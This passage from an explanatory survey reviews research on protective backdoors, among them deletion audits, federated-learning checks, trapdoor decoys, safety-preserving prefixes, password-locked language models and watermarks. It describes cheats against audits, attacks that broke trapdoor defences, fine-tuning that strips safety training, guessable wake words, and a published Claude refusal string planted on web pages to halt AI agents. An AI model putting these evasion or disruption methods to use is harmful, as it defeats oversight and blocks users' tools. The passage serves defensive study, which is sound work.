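She would wrongly accuse about 1.1% of honest companies and miss about 0.16% of dishonest ones. If she required 8 matches, false accusations would fall to 0.04%, but she would miss 2.1% of dishonest companies. More queries reduce both errors. With 30 queries and a threshold of 10 matches, both error rates are below 0.1%.

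The two rates were usually further apart than that in the experiments. Sommer and colleagues had 5% of users mark half of their data, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 91.0% to 90.5%. They also tested their method against a server that reconstructs likely triggers and retrains the model to ignore them.

| Data | Activation rate, data deleted | Activation rate, data kept | Data kept, server fights back |
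|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 11.0% | 95.6% | 66.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 7.8% | 95.7% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 93.9% | 85.2% |
| News articles (AG News) | 26.5% | 95.6% | Not tested |

With 30 queries and a 0.1% limit on false accusations, a user with these average rates would miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 violations, even when the server tries to counter the backdoor.

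Some users had a high activation rate, well above the average, even though the model had never trained on their data. Sommer and colleagues think another user happened to choose a similar trigger and the same target label. Those users would falsely accuse an honest company, and extra queries wouldn't help, because every query uses the same trigger. Trying a different random trigger wouldn't reveal this collision either. Giving each user several triggers with different targets would help, since they are unlikely to all collide.

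A lone user had a 3.8% chance of clearing a dishonest server on CIFAR-10 and an 8.1% chance on news articles, far above what the average rates suggest. When three users pooled their results, the chance fell to below 1 in 100,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1 in 2,500 on news articles.

The method works only if users can alter their data before handing it over and have at least a few dozen examples. They also need to send their queries anonymously, or the company could prepare a special model for the person checking. The test covers only one model, so it can't show whether the company still has the files in storage or has used them in another product.

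### What a vanished mark proves

Later critics have focused on companies that cheat. A deletion request tells the company which examples the user wants deleted, and those examples contain the trigger. In *Really Unlearned?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that the company can briefly fine-tune the model on these examples with their correct labels. This removes the backdoor but can leave whatever else the model learned from the user. It costs less than real unlearning, so a company that only wants to save money has a reason to do it.

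Xu and colleagues' remedy is to test with an example that the deletion request doesn't name. The user uploads slightly altered pictures that together make the model misclassify another picture. She asks the company to delete the altered pictures, then checks whether the model still misclassifies the other one. A company that patches only the model's answers for the pictures in the request won't know which other answer to fix. Xu and colleagues also object to ordinary backdoor checks because planted backdoors are a security risk for the service, so a company may not want its users to plant them.

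A company could also delete the marked examples and keep everything else. *SMS* (2025) points out that a backdoor ties the model only to the marked samples, so the check does not cover the user's genuine ones. In the setup Sommer and colleagues tested, half of each participating user's data was unmarked.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler way to cheat. The company retrains without the user's data, but replaces each of her examples with the most similar one it is still allowed to use. The new model therefore passes the backdoor check, yet still learns much of what her data would have taught it. This method can even pass a stricter check in which an auditor repeats every training step.

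*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes replacing the comparison of answers before and after deletion with a cryptographic proof that the company carried out the deletion procedure correctly. Such proofs are much stronger evidence than a backdoor, but they require a lot of computation and the company's cooperation. Xue and colleagues doubt that current versions are practical for large models.

The backdoor check is therefore much better at catching a violation than at confirming a deletion. If the mark still works, and nobody else chose a similar one, the user has good evidence that the company kept her data. If the mark has stopped working, the company may have deleted the data, patched the mark, or trained the model on so much new data that the mark wore off. Because marks can wear off, Sommer and colleagues advise users to measure both rates close to the time of the request.

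An honest company can use the same check on itself, where cheating is not a concern. It can plant a mark in some test data, run its own deletion process and see whether the mark goes away. This would catch bugs and show how well a low-compute unlearning method works compared with full retraining.

### Marks that are meant to fade

In federated learning, several organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train one model without pooling their data. Each computes an update from its own records and sends only that update to a central server, which averages the updates and returns the new model. Participants often encrypt their updates so that the server can combine them without reading individual ones. This protects the records, but it leaves participants unable to tell whether the server included everyone's update. An outside contractor running the server might skip some updates to save computing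 costs, or leave one out to favour a rival.

Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, let participants check this with backdoors that last only a short time. In each round, a secret schedule makes one participant the verifier. The verifier has a private trigger, a patch of two by two pixels in a position of its own choosing, and a target label. It adds to its normal update a second component that teaches the model this backdoor. When the server averages honestly, the new weights are

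$$
\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i-\frac{\eta\,s}{n}\,g_{\text{mark}} .
$$

Here n is the number of participants, η (eta) is the size of the training step, g_i is the ordinary update from participant i, and g_mark is the component that installs the backdoor. Averaging weakens g_mark by a factor of n, so the verifier first multiplies it by s, which was 10 in the experiments. If the server leaves out the verifier's update, the last term disappears.

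The verifier then tries its trigger on the new model and accepts the round if at least 70% of the marked pictures receive the target label. In tests on three sets of small images, this share stayed above 70% when the server was honest and fell to about 10% when the server omitted the verifier.

The marks used here should fade with further training, unlike ownership marks, which have to survive years of it. Otherwise, dozens of old backdoors would interfere with one another and lower the model's accuracy. Qin and colleagues rely on neural networks' tendency to lose what training doesn't repeat. When they continued with clean updates only, no old trigger's success rate rose back above 70%. That means old marks won't confuse later checks, but a trigger that still worked half the time would also have stayed below 70%. Perhaps for that reason, each participant finishes by training its own copy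 on clean data, after which accuracy was close to that of a model without any marks.

A server that omits a share ρ (rho) of the participants in each of k rounds gets caught with probability

$$
P(\text{caught}) = 1-(1-\rho)^k .
$$

If the server drops 10% of them each time, the probability of detecting it is 65% after 10 rounds and over 99.99% after 100. This assumes that the test never fails and that the server can't predict who is checking. A server that cheats only once, against one participant out of 50, has a 98% chance of going undetected.

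The main advantage is speed. For the largest network tested, planting and checking the mark took about one second per round, compared with 1,934 seconds for an existing cryptographic method. However, the evidence is weaker. The check can reveal that the verifier's update is missing, but a server that gave the update less weight might stay above the 70% threshold. The tests also covered only small image-classification networks.

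The scheme depends on keeping the verification schedule secret, but the server may be able to learn it. Participants take turns verifying in a fixed order that repeats every n rounds, and each verifier announces whether it accepts the result. Qin and colleagues don't discuss what happens if the server can tell who made the announcement. It could then behave honestly for one full cycle, record the order, and afterwards include each round's verifier while dropping any other participants it chose. Anonymous announcements or a new random order for each cycle should prevent this with little overhead.

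## Can planted triggers make a model safer or control who may use it?

Ownership marks and deletion checks matter only when somebody runs a test, but other protective backdoors have to work whenever people use the model. A defender may want to catch attackers, preserve a model's safety training after customers retrain it, or withhold answers from people without a password. These uses leave less room for error. An ownership mark that fails on a tenth of its triggers still identifies a stolen model, but a password lock that fails on a tenth of questions exposes a tenth of what it protects.

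### Decoys for attackers

People who attack image classifiers with adversarial examples usually let a computer search for them. The search makes small changes to a picture, each one bringing the classifier closer to a wrong label of the attacker's choice. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed trapdoors, the deliberate weak spots mentioned earlier, which give this search an easy way to succeed. Building one takes three steps:

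1. For each label, the defender chooses a faint pattern, such as five small squares in random positions, blended into the picture at 10% strength. She trains the network to give that label to any picture containing the pattern, using the usual two-part training objective.
2. She runs many pictures with the pattern through the finished network and averages the activity of the neurons just before the output. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
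3. When a new picture arrives, she compares the activity it causes with the signature for the label the network has given it. If the two are too similar, she rejects the picture.

In symbols, the signature S and the test for a new picture x′ are

$$
S=\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x+\Delta)\big], \qquad \text{reject } x' \text{ if } \cos\big(g(x'),\,S\big)>\varphi ,
$$

where Δ is the pattern, g(x) the neurons' activity for picture x, and φ (phi) a threshold. Shan and colleagues set φ so that the detector wrongly rejected 5% of honest pictures. Nobody has to activate this kind of backdoor on purpose, because the attacker's search stumbles on something close to the trigger by itself.

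The researchers tested six standard attacks on four tasks, from reading handwritten digits to recognising the faces of 1,283 people. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the attacks, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about one percentage point at most. When an attacker trained a substitute for a traffic-sign network by querying it, the substitute also picked up the trapdoor, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks prepared using the substitute.

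None of those attacks was designed with trapdoors in mind. Before the paper was published, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini offered to design some that were. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reports that the basic version's detection rate fell to 0%, even though the signature was kept secret, and that the work took two and a half hours from first opening the code.

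Shan and colleagues included Carlini's attacks in their final paper and tried two repairs. They planted several trapdoors per label, and they computed the signature from a random 5% of the neurons, which the defender can redraw at any time. On handwritten digits, these changes cut the attacks' success rate from nearly 90% to about 40%. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked the amended defence on CIFAR-10 with full knowledge of the network and the detector. Nearly every attack succeeded when the detector was set to reject the usual 5% of clean images. Even when it was strict enough to reject half of them, it stopped fewer than one attack in ten.

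A trapdoor may still catch people who run off-the-shelf attacks without knowing it is there, but it offers little protection against anyone who knows about it. *Trap-MID* (2024) extends the idea to model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct training data, such as a person's face, from a trained model.

*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses decoys in language models without a trigger. Attackers often automate their search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and rely on a second program to judge whether an answer is harmful. Simko and colleagues wrote decoy answers that such judges tend to rate as harmful but that are useless in practice. One decoy for a question about building malware starts by telling the user to tap the Ctrl key three times. They then trained models to avoid both decoys and real harmful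 answers, but to prefer the decoys if the defences fail. In most settings this made jailbreaks rarer as well as less useful. An attacker who has a better judge or reads the answers can still tell decoys from real harmful answers. No input switches the behaviour on, so this isn't a backdoor and has no secret trigger that could leak.

### Keeping safety training in force

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them its weights. Customers can use this service to remove the model's safety training. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning an OpenAI model on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, was enough to do this.

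The company can undo part of the damage by mixing a handful of safety examples, meaning harmful questions with refusals, into whatever the customer uploads, but doing better this way takes many more examples. Wang and colleagues noticed that backdoor attackers have solved much the same problem, since a few poisoned examples can control a model trained on a large clean dataset. Their method, BackdoorAlign, puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens in front of each safety example. The customer's examples don't have the prefix, so the model learns to associate it with refusing harmful requests. Once the model is in use, the company silently adds the prefix to every conversation.

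They tested the method with 11 safety examples against 100 harmful ones. The table shows how many of 275 harmful questions each model answered without using a recognised refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack, no defence | With 11 plain safety examples | With 11 prefixed safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
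| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

Searching for set phrases is a crude measure of harm, but GPT-4's ratings of the answers showed the same pattern. The defence restored Llama 2's original level of safety almost completely, but GPT-3.5 with the defence still gave nearly three times as many harmful answers as before the attack. Scores on general benchmarks were about the same with and without the defence.

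The defense depends on both the training and the prefix. When Wang and colleagues left the prefix out of conversations with the defended Llama 2, harmful answers rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the prefix to a model trained on plain safety examples hardly changed the rate (33.1% with it, 34.9% without), as expected, since that model had never seen the meaningless string.

A customer with a real purpose would probably hide the harmful examples among useful ones. Wang and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 conversation-summary examples and 100 harmful ones. The harmful-answer rate was 72% with no defence, 23% with plain safety examples and 11% with prefixed ones. Fine-tuning on the summaries alone gave 7%, so the prefixed examples undid most of the damage, and the model's summaries were only slightly worse.

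Ordinary text can also serve as the prefix. When Llama 2's standard system prompt, a paragraph asking for safe and honest answers, replaced the random string, the rate was 7.6%. Most of the benefit thus came from having a consistent marker in both training and use. The random string's main advantage is that customers can't guess it. A customer who knew the prefix could put it in front of harmful training examples and weaken its link with refusals.

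BackdoorAlign works only while the company runs the model and controls every prompt, because anyone who has the weights can leave out the prefix. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues list four other defences from 2024 and 2025 that try to make the safety training itself harder to undo: Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and Tamper-Resistant Safeguards. The last is meant for models with public weights, which BackdoorAlign can't protect. Li and colleagues did not test any of the four alongside BackdoorAlign, and success rates from separate papers wouldn't show which is better because the attacks and models differ. BackdoorAlign's figures come from two models released in 2023, so a company choosing a defence today would have to compare the options on its current model.

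### Passwords inside the model

A trigger can also unlock answers. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that discusses prescription drugs with licensed doctors but not with the public. Their key is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt. They trained models on pairs of answers to the same question, one detailed and one a refusal. For a protected question, the model learns to prefer the detailed answer if the key is present and the refusal if it is absent. It learns to answer other questions with or without the key.

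In the medical test, the three Llama models made the right choice between answering and refusing at least 99.7% of the time. When given the key, they answered medical questions about as well as models trained on the same material without a lock.

A second test protected facts about a few invented authors, while facts about others stayed public. Accuracy was slightly lower, between 94.8% and 98.1%, but a model with no lock would have scored 90.9%, because it should answer most of the test questions anyway. The published precision and recall figures are consistent with a test of 3,600 public questions and 400 protected ones, with each protected question asked both with and without the key. If that was the design, the models answered about 1%, 11% and 17% of the protected questions without the key. The two higher rates would be hard for a hospital or a law firm to accept.

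Liu and colleagues also tried random wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length, and report that the models refused every protected question. This is hard to reconcile with the failures when there was no key, unless an unfamiliar string itself makes a refusal more likely. Guessing the real key by chance is practically impossible, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of ten tokens. The experiments don't show whether a jailbreak prompt could extract the protected answers without any key, which an outsider would be more likely to try.

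*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to lock the whole model instead of one subject. The method is for a company that fine-tunes a model through another firm's service and reaches it with an API key, a code that identifies the company's account. If the key leaks, a stranger can use the model. To prevent this, Su and colleagues put the wake words "Hey! SylphicMind!" in front of 90% of the training questions and kept the correct answers. They left the other 10% without wake words and changed the answers to "Sorry, I don't know." The model therefore behaves oddly until it gets the trigger, the reverse of a typical backdoor, in which the trigger causes the odd behaviour.

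On six open models, the lock usually let through fewer than 5% of questions that lacked the wake words, though the worst result was 14%. The researchers also locked GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It then answered 98% of multiple-choice questions with the wake words and 1% without them. For medical conversations, the figures were 99% and 19%.

The choice of wake word strongly affects how easily others can unlock the model. When Su and colleagues used the single word "Vivid", the synonyms "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" unlocked the model on almost every question, and the unrelated word "Spark" did so on a third of them. The invented name "SylphicMind" resisted most guesses, but "EtherealMind" unlocked the model 99.8% of the time. The training data contained no examples of the model refusing a question that came with a near miss, so the model was never trained to require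 the exact wake word. Adding such examples, as careful developers of other backdoors do, would probably help. Su and colleagues point out that repeated guessing would cause a conspicuous number of refusals, but that helps only if somebody is watching for them.

### Passwords compared with ordinary access checks

Most online services control access outside the model, using a server that checks who is logged in and decides what that person may do. Liu and colleagues considered two ways of applying this to a language model. One is to train and maintain separate models for doctors and the public. The other is to screen a general model's answers, which they think would block too much because a single answer can mix protected and public information.

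That is a reasonable objection to a filter that can only pass or block a finished answer. But a server can also give the model different instructions for different users, or ask for a new answer when it blocks the first. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with any of these alternatives, so their experiments show that a trigger can control access, but not that it works better.

A trigger also doesn't remove the need to check who is using the model. SudoLM's key doesn't show that its user is a doctor, so somebody has to verify that before handing it out. If the server adds the key after a doctor logs in, the login controls access and the trigger only turns it on. If doctors type the key themselves, they are all sharing one password.

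Once a doctor passes the key on, the model can't distinguish the new user from a doctor. The operator can't cancel one person's access without changing the key for everyone, which requires retraining the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed key is inflexible and warn that a leak could lead to misuse of the protected information. With individual accounts, an operator can close one account in seconds, see what its holder asked and limit the number of attempts.

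Su and colleagues argue that wake words keep some of their value after a leak. They think the words would effectively prevent unauthorised services, because anyone using the model must still address it by the name its owner gave it. This seems optimistic, since someone running such a service could add the words automatically, without customers seeing them. In many companies the wake words would also sit in the same software as the API key, so one leak might expose both. Replacing a stolen API key is simpler and completely effective.

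A lock inside the model makes more sense when no server stands between the user and the model, for example when the model runs on a customer's own machines. But the customer then has the weights, including the protected knowledge, and can try to fine-tune the refusals away. In the BackdoorAlign experiments, fine-tuning on a hundred examples was enough to undo Llama 2's safety training. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested their locks against such fine-tuning.

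### Four uses in one benchmark

*Backdoor4Good* applies the same tests to backdoors for safety, access control and two other uses. Li and colleagues planted each backdoor separately in four chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. They trained each model with LoRA for two to four minutes, using 200 examples with a trigger in the system prompt and 200 without. The table gives the range of activation rates across the four models.

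| Task | Behaviour with the trigger | Behaviour without it | Activation with the trigger | Activation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses harmful requests | Does not refuse | 100% | 0–2% |
| Style | Opens with a set friendly sentence | Answers plainly | 94–100% | 0–4% |
| Model identity | Names its maker | Calls itself an AI assistant | 100% | 0% |
| Access control | Answers medical questions | Gives a disclaimer | 82–100% | 0% |

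Li and colleagues report an average activation rate of 97% with the trigger and under 2% without it, although their 16 individual results with the trigger average 98.5%. The 82% figure is for access control on Gemma 2. Planting the behaviours took very little data. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, 10 to 20 triggered examples were nearly as effective as 200, and triggers of a few tokens worked about as well as long ones.

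To test whether the backdoors persist, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, either on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, or on computer code. Most of the planted behaviours persisted after training on Dolly, but training on code weakened some of them, and in certain models the safety behaviour weakened more than the others. When a backdoor failed, its trigger usually stopped working rather than causing a new behaviour. They add that the triggers last best if later training data leave the system prompt alone. They call the result tamper-resistance, but they tested only routine retraining, not deliberate attempts to remove the backdoors.

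They also planted all four backdoors in the same model. Activation was nearly perfect in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In Gemma 2, access control became much less reliable, while the other three backdoors still worked. Li and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which strong behaviours such as safety suppress weaker ones. Gemma 2 may instead have learned access control badly. They describe that backdoor as highly reliable on its own, but its 82% was the lowest of all the single-trigger results. Either way, the conflict is a problem for systems with several levels of access, each with its own key, which Liu and colleagues suggest as an improvement to SudoLM.

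### Did the models keep their abilities?

Li and colleagues say that the backdoors left the models' general abilities intact, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for activation. One of their five tests, RTE, asks whether one sentence follows from another. Every model scored exactly 0.50 after every kind of training, which is what guessing between the two possible answers would give. Because the models couldn't do the task to begin with, the test can't reveal any damage.

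A related test, MNLI, has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33%. The two Llama models scored between 36% and 42%, so they had little room to decline here either. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, most scores were high, but Qwen2.5 got 86% after the safety training and only 72% after the access-control training. Li and colleagues still describe the scores on these three tests as nearly identical across tasks. The other two tests, which rate open-ended answers out of ten, are more reassuring because each model's scores differed by less than a point between tasks. Overall, a collapse in ability is unlikely, but a noticeable loss on particular tasks remains possible.

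The safety result needs a similar qualification. In the paper's example, a user asks for an app that helps drivers evade speed cameras, and the model refuses with the trigger but complies without it. The activation rates suggest this was typical, since the model almost never refused without the trigger. That shows the trigger controls the behaviour, but it is a bad default for a safety feature, because the protection disappears if the operator forgets the trigger or somebody else runs the weights. SudoLM fails more safely, because losing the key leads to refusals.

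Li and colleagues also describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent and easy to understand, unlike an attacker's. In their experiments, this is true for the model's owner, who controls the triggers and can inspect and explain them, but not for end users, who can't see them. A user who gets a refusal, or an answer naming a particular company, can't tell that a hidden instruction caused it, and an outside auditor could check the triggers only if the owner declared them.

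### When a simpler tool would do

Several of these jobs don't need a backdoor. The style task adds a fixed sentence to each answer, which a line of ordinary code could do every time. Code could also add a statement of who made the model if it runs on its owner's servers. Planting that statement in the weights helps only if somebody copies them, and then it has to survive the same attacks as any other ownership mark. For access control on a server, individual accounts and a different system prompt for each group of users are easier to change than a trained key.

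Li and colleagues claim that triggers are shorter and more stable than ordinary prompts. This may be true, and a short trigger does save computing power when it replaces a long instruction in every conversation. But they don't compare their trained models with models given the instruction in plain words, so it is unclear how much of the 97% is due to the backdoor. Modern chat models already follow requests such as "begin with a friendly sentence" quite reliably.

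Plain instructions are less dependable for safety because users can sometimes persuade a model to disregard them, and a model that a customer has fine-tuned on harmful examples may ignore them. BackdoorAlign has an advantage here because its trained prefix kept working after an attack that had removed nearly all of Llama 2's refusals. It also needs only 11 examples, and the company already controls both the training run and the prompts.

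The same company could also run a separate filter over the model's answers. Because the filter is separate, a customer's fine-tuning can't weaken it, and the company can update it without retraining the model. But it requires extra computing, and it sometimes blocks harmless answers and lets harmful ones through. The company could use both methods, with the prefix preventing most harmful answers and the filter catching some of the rest. Wang and colleagues tested the prefix only on its own, so it is unclear how much it would add for a company that already has a good filter.

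## Can a protective trigger be turned against users?

Suppose a company sells carmakers a neural network that reads road signs. To recognise stolen copies, the company has planted an ownership mark that makes the network label any sign with a small black-and-white square on it as "speed limit". The company later uses the mark in court against a rival, and a picture of the square enters the public case file. A stranger prints the square on stickers and puts one on a stop sign. Cars that run the network, including those made by paying customers, may now fail to stop there.

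The stranger is carrying out the attack from *BadNets* using a backdoor that the company planted and tested. The same properties that made the mark good evidence make the sticker effective. In *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) put such a square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and gave them all the same label. The trained network gave that label to every test picture with the square, but still classified 91.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 92.5% for an unmarked network. A real sticker, seen at an angle in the rain, would work less often. But to disable the trigger, the company has to retrain a network it designed to keep the mark, then update every car.

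Strangers can also fool an unmarked network with adversarial examples, but a leaked trigger makes the attack much easier, because one pattern works on any sign and the stranger needs neither a copy of the network nor any skill.

### Leaks, guesses and accidents

A trigger can become known without a court case. An employee can pass it on, and anyone with a marked dataset can search it for the marked examples. Some people will guess a trigger that is close enough to work, as with the wake word that a similar invented name could replace. Marks in datasets spread furthest because every model trained on the data acquires the backdoor, including models trained by people who had permission to use the data.

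A leaked trigger harms other people only if a stranger can put it into inputs those people rely on. Somebody who types a language model's secret trigger into a private chat gets a strange answer and harms nobody. A trigger placed in a road sign, web page, email or shared document can harm others, because one person creates the input and another person's model processes it.

Triggers can also go off by accident. At the accident rate measured for the language-model mark DNF, a service that answers a million prompts a day would give the planted reply to about 300 people who had done nothing unusual. The reply is a short, irrelevant sentence, which is annoying but seldom dangerous. Accidents at that rate would add little to the errors of an image classifier that already gets several pictures in a hundred wrong. Accidents matter more if things that look like the trigger are common where the model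 is used, or if the planted response is drastic.

### Making the errors unpredictable

Li and colleagues object to giving every marked picture the same wrong label, because anyone who knows the trigger can then make the model produce that label. They propose a dataset mark that causes errors without steering the model toward any particular class. The owner adds the square to a tenth of the pictures as before, but draws each one's label at random from all the classes. The network then learns that the square does not predict the label.

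To measure how scattered the errors are, they take the test pictures of each true class j and record the share P_i of them that the network puts in class i. They then average the entropy of these shares over the classes:

$$
D=\sum_{j}\frac{N_j}{N}\,H\big(P^{(j)}\big),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_i P_i\log P_i ,
$$

where N_j of the N test pictures belong to class j. If all marked stop signs become speed limits, and every other class also goes to a single label, D is 0. With the usual fixed label it was exactly that. With random labels it was 2.25 on CIFAR-10, close to the maximum for ten classes, which is 2.30 if the researchers used natural logarithms. The network misclassified 92.3% of the marked pictures.

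The owner can still test for the mark by adding the trigger to pictures that the suspect model classifies correctly and checking whether the probability of the correct label drops by more than 0.25. The test's p-value was about 10⁻³⁶ for a CIFAR-10 model trained on the marked data and about 10⁻¹⁰ for one trained on a 50-class part of ImageNet. Unmarked models gave p-values of 1.

Anyone who looks at the marked pictures can easily spot random labels, so Li and colleagues also designed a version that leaves the labels correct. It makes faint changes to the pictures, chosen so that a network trained on them will be wrong and uncertain when the trigger appears. This hides the mark better but lowers accuracy more, from 92.5% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.3% to 59.6% on the ImageNet pictures.

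Li and colleagues overstate their case when they call the result harmless. With ten equally likely labels, a stop sign with the square still gets a label other than "stop" nine times in ten, and any of those wrong labels could endanger a driver approaching a junction. The errors are also partly predictable. A trained network always gives the same picture the same answer, so an attacker with a copy of the network could try the square in different sizes and positions until the desired label came up, probably after about ten tries. The researchers describe the remaining threat as minor, acknowledge that attackers could misuse the method, and advise people to train only on data from trusted sources. That advice doesn't help here, because the trusted source planted the mark.

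### Marking a model with correct answers

In *Domain Watermark*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that no watermark based on planted errors can be harmless, whether the errors are predictable or not. They define a "harmful degree" as the share of the owner's test images that a marked model gets wrong. An ordinary backdoor watermark needs a high harmful degree, because the wrong answers are the owner's evidence that a model carries the mark.

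Their alternative is to make the marked model right where other models are wrong:

1. The owner trains a program that redraws pictures in a style that ordinary networks misread, while each picture keeps its true class.
2. She then computes faint changes to a tenth of her training pictures that together teach a network to read this style. No pixel changes by more than about 6% of the brightness range, and the labels stay correct. The search also penalises changes that would help the network with other unfamiliar styles, so that the skill remains peculiar to her data.
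3. To test a suspect model, she submits pictures in their original and redrawn forms and compares the probabilities of the correct label.

On CIFAR-10, that probability fell by an average of 0.80 when an unmarked network was given the redrawn versions, but by only 0.04 for a marked one. The marked network classified 90% of the redrawn pictures correctly, compared with 13% for unmarked networks. If the redrawing program leaks, a stranger gains almost nothing against the marked network, because it classifies the redrawn pictures about as well as any others. The mark still fits the general definition of a backdoor, since it is a planted response to a trigger, even though the response is the correct answer. Guo and colleagues, however, describe it as the first dataset mark not based on a backdoor.

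They tested this mark and the older ones under the same conditions, on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small pictures:

| What the trigger causes | Harmful degree, CIFAR-10 | Harmful degree, Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed wrong label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| Scattered errors, from random labels | 0.85 | 0.84 | 91.5% | 56.1% |
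| Scattered errors, from correct labels | 0.89 | 0.81 | 86.3% | 51.8% |
| Correct answers on redrawn pictures | 0.10 | 0.42 | 90.9% | 59.1% |

The 0.42 in the last row is almost the same as that network's 41% error rate on ordinary pictures, so it reflects the difficulty of the task rather than damage from the mark.

The evidence is weaker on harder tasks, though. A marked network can't classify redrawn pictures much better than ordinary ones, so on Tiny-ImageNet it got only 58% of the redrawn pictures right. The p-value rose from about 10⁻⁵⁴ on CIFAR-10 to about 10⁻⁶, which is still convincing. Guo and colleagues call this loss an unavoidable sacrifice for harmlessness. The test probably also risks false accusations, because a network that is unusually good with unfamiliar pictures might classify the redrawn ones correctly without having trained on the owner's data. The risk would be greater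 the better an innocent developer's model is, so an owner would have to check the test against the strongest unrelated models she can find.

### Moving the mark into the explanation

*Explanation as a Watermark* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark who owns a model by changing the explanation for its answer but not the answer itself. Researchers often explain a classifier's decision by hiding parts of a picture and seeing how the classifier's confidence changes. If hiding the top left corner makes the classifier less confident that the picture shows a stop sign, that corner counted in favour of the answer, and if it makes the classifier more confident, the corner counted against it.

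The owner divides a secret trigger picture into k parts and submits many copies, each with a random selection of parts blacked out. She then calculates how much each part matters:

$$
w=(M^{\top}M+\lambda I)^{-1}M^{\top}v .
$$

M is a table with a row for each copy and a column for each part, containing 1 where the part is visible and 0 where it is hidden. The vector v contains the network's confidence in the correct label for each copy. λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable, and I is the identity matrix. The result w has one weight per part, and only the sign of each weight matters. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it until the signs form a pattern she chose, while keeping its answer for the whole picture correct. Shao and colleagues used a small image of the letters "AI" as the pattern.

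Researchers planted patterns of 64, 256 and 1,024 signs in image classifiers, and at least 98.9% of the signs came out as intended. Unmarked models matched about half, the share expected by chance. Accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, and by 3.5 points in the worst case. Language models lost more performance. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a 128-sign pattern raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by 13 to 24% depending on the dataset. A 32-sign pattern raised it by 1 to 8%.

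Someone who steals this trigger can make the model give a right answer for odd reasons. That could mislead a person who checks the model's reasoning by looking at explanations of its answers, but it won't make a car miss a stop sign. The drawback for the owner is a more complicated test. She has to send up to several hundred partly blacked-out copies of one picture, and an operator who notices them can refuse to answer.

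The experiments also used too lenient a threshold for accepting a mark. Shao and colleagues put a forger's chance of success at 1 in 2ᵏ, which is the chance of matching every sign. But their test accepts any match with a p-value of 0.01 or less, which about one random attempt in a hundred would achieve. One unmarked model came close, with a p-value of 0.012. A stricter threshold would solve this for image classifiers without rejecting the real marks, which had p-values of 10⁻¹³ or lower.

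Even so, designers still use triggers that cause predictable errors. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, a 2025 paper on ownership marks, defines a trigger set as inputs that each carry a "predetermined target label". *X-Mark* (2026) marks collections of medical images, and models trained on them misclassify marked images as one chosen class. If that trigger leaked, someone who could alter a scan might be able to change how the model classifies it. Designers keep using fixed labels partly because they are simple and give strong evidence of ownership. Owners who want to mark a safety-critical model should accept somewhat weaker evidence so that the model still gives correct answers.

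### The refusal test string for Claude

A published trigger for Anthropic's Claude models gives some idea of what people do once a trigger is widely known. Anthropic uses classifiers that can cut off an answer if it seems to break the company's policies. The developer of a product built on Claude then receives an incomplete answer marked as a refusal, and has to remove the offending message from the conversation or the refusals continue. Anthropic's documentation included a string of characters that always caused a refusal, so that developers could test how their software handled one without writing a harmful request.

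The string had the same effect when it came from somebody else. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists support tickets, wiki pages, error logs, and group chats as places where an outsider could leave it. If the software stored the conversation and resent it with each new question, one copy of the string blocked every later answer until somebody removed it.

Some people used the string to keep Claude away. The blogger Aphyr, tired of AI-written spam, put it on every page of a website, and Claude chats paused when users asked about those pages. The string worked only inside HTML tags for computer code, and sometimes with a delay, because Claude often read a stored copy of the page. Others used the string to disrupt people's AI tools. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on an AI agent's blog, reports that someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and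 that every scheduled session ended when the agent fetched the page.

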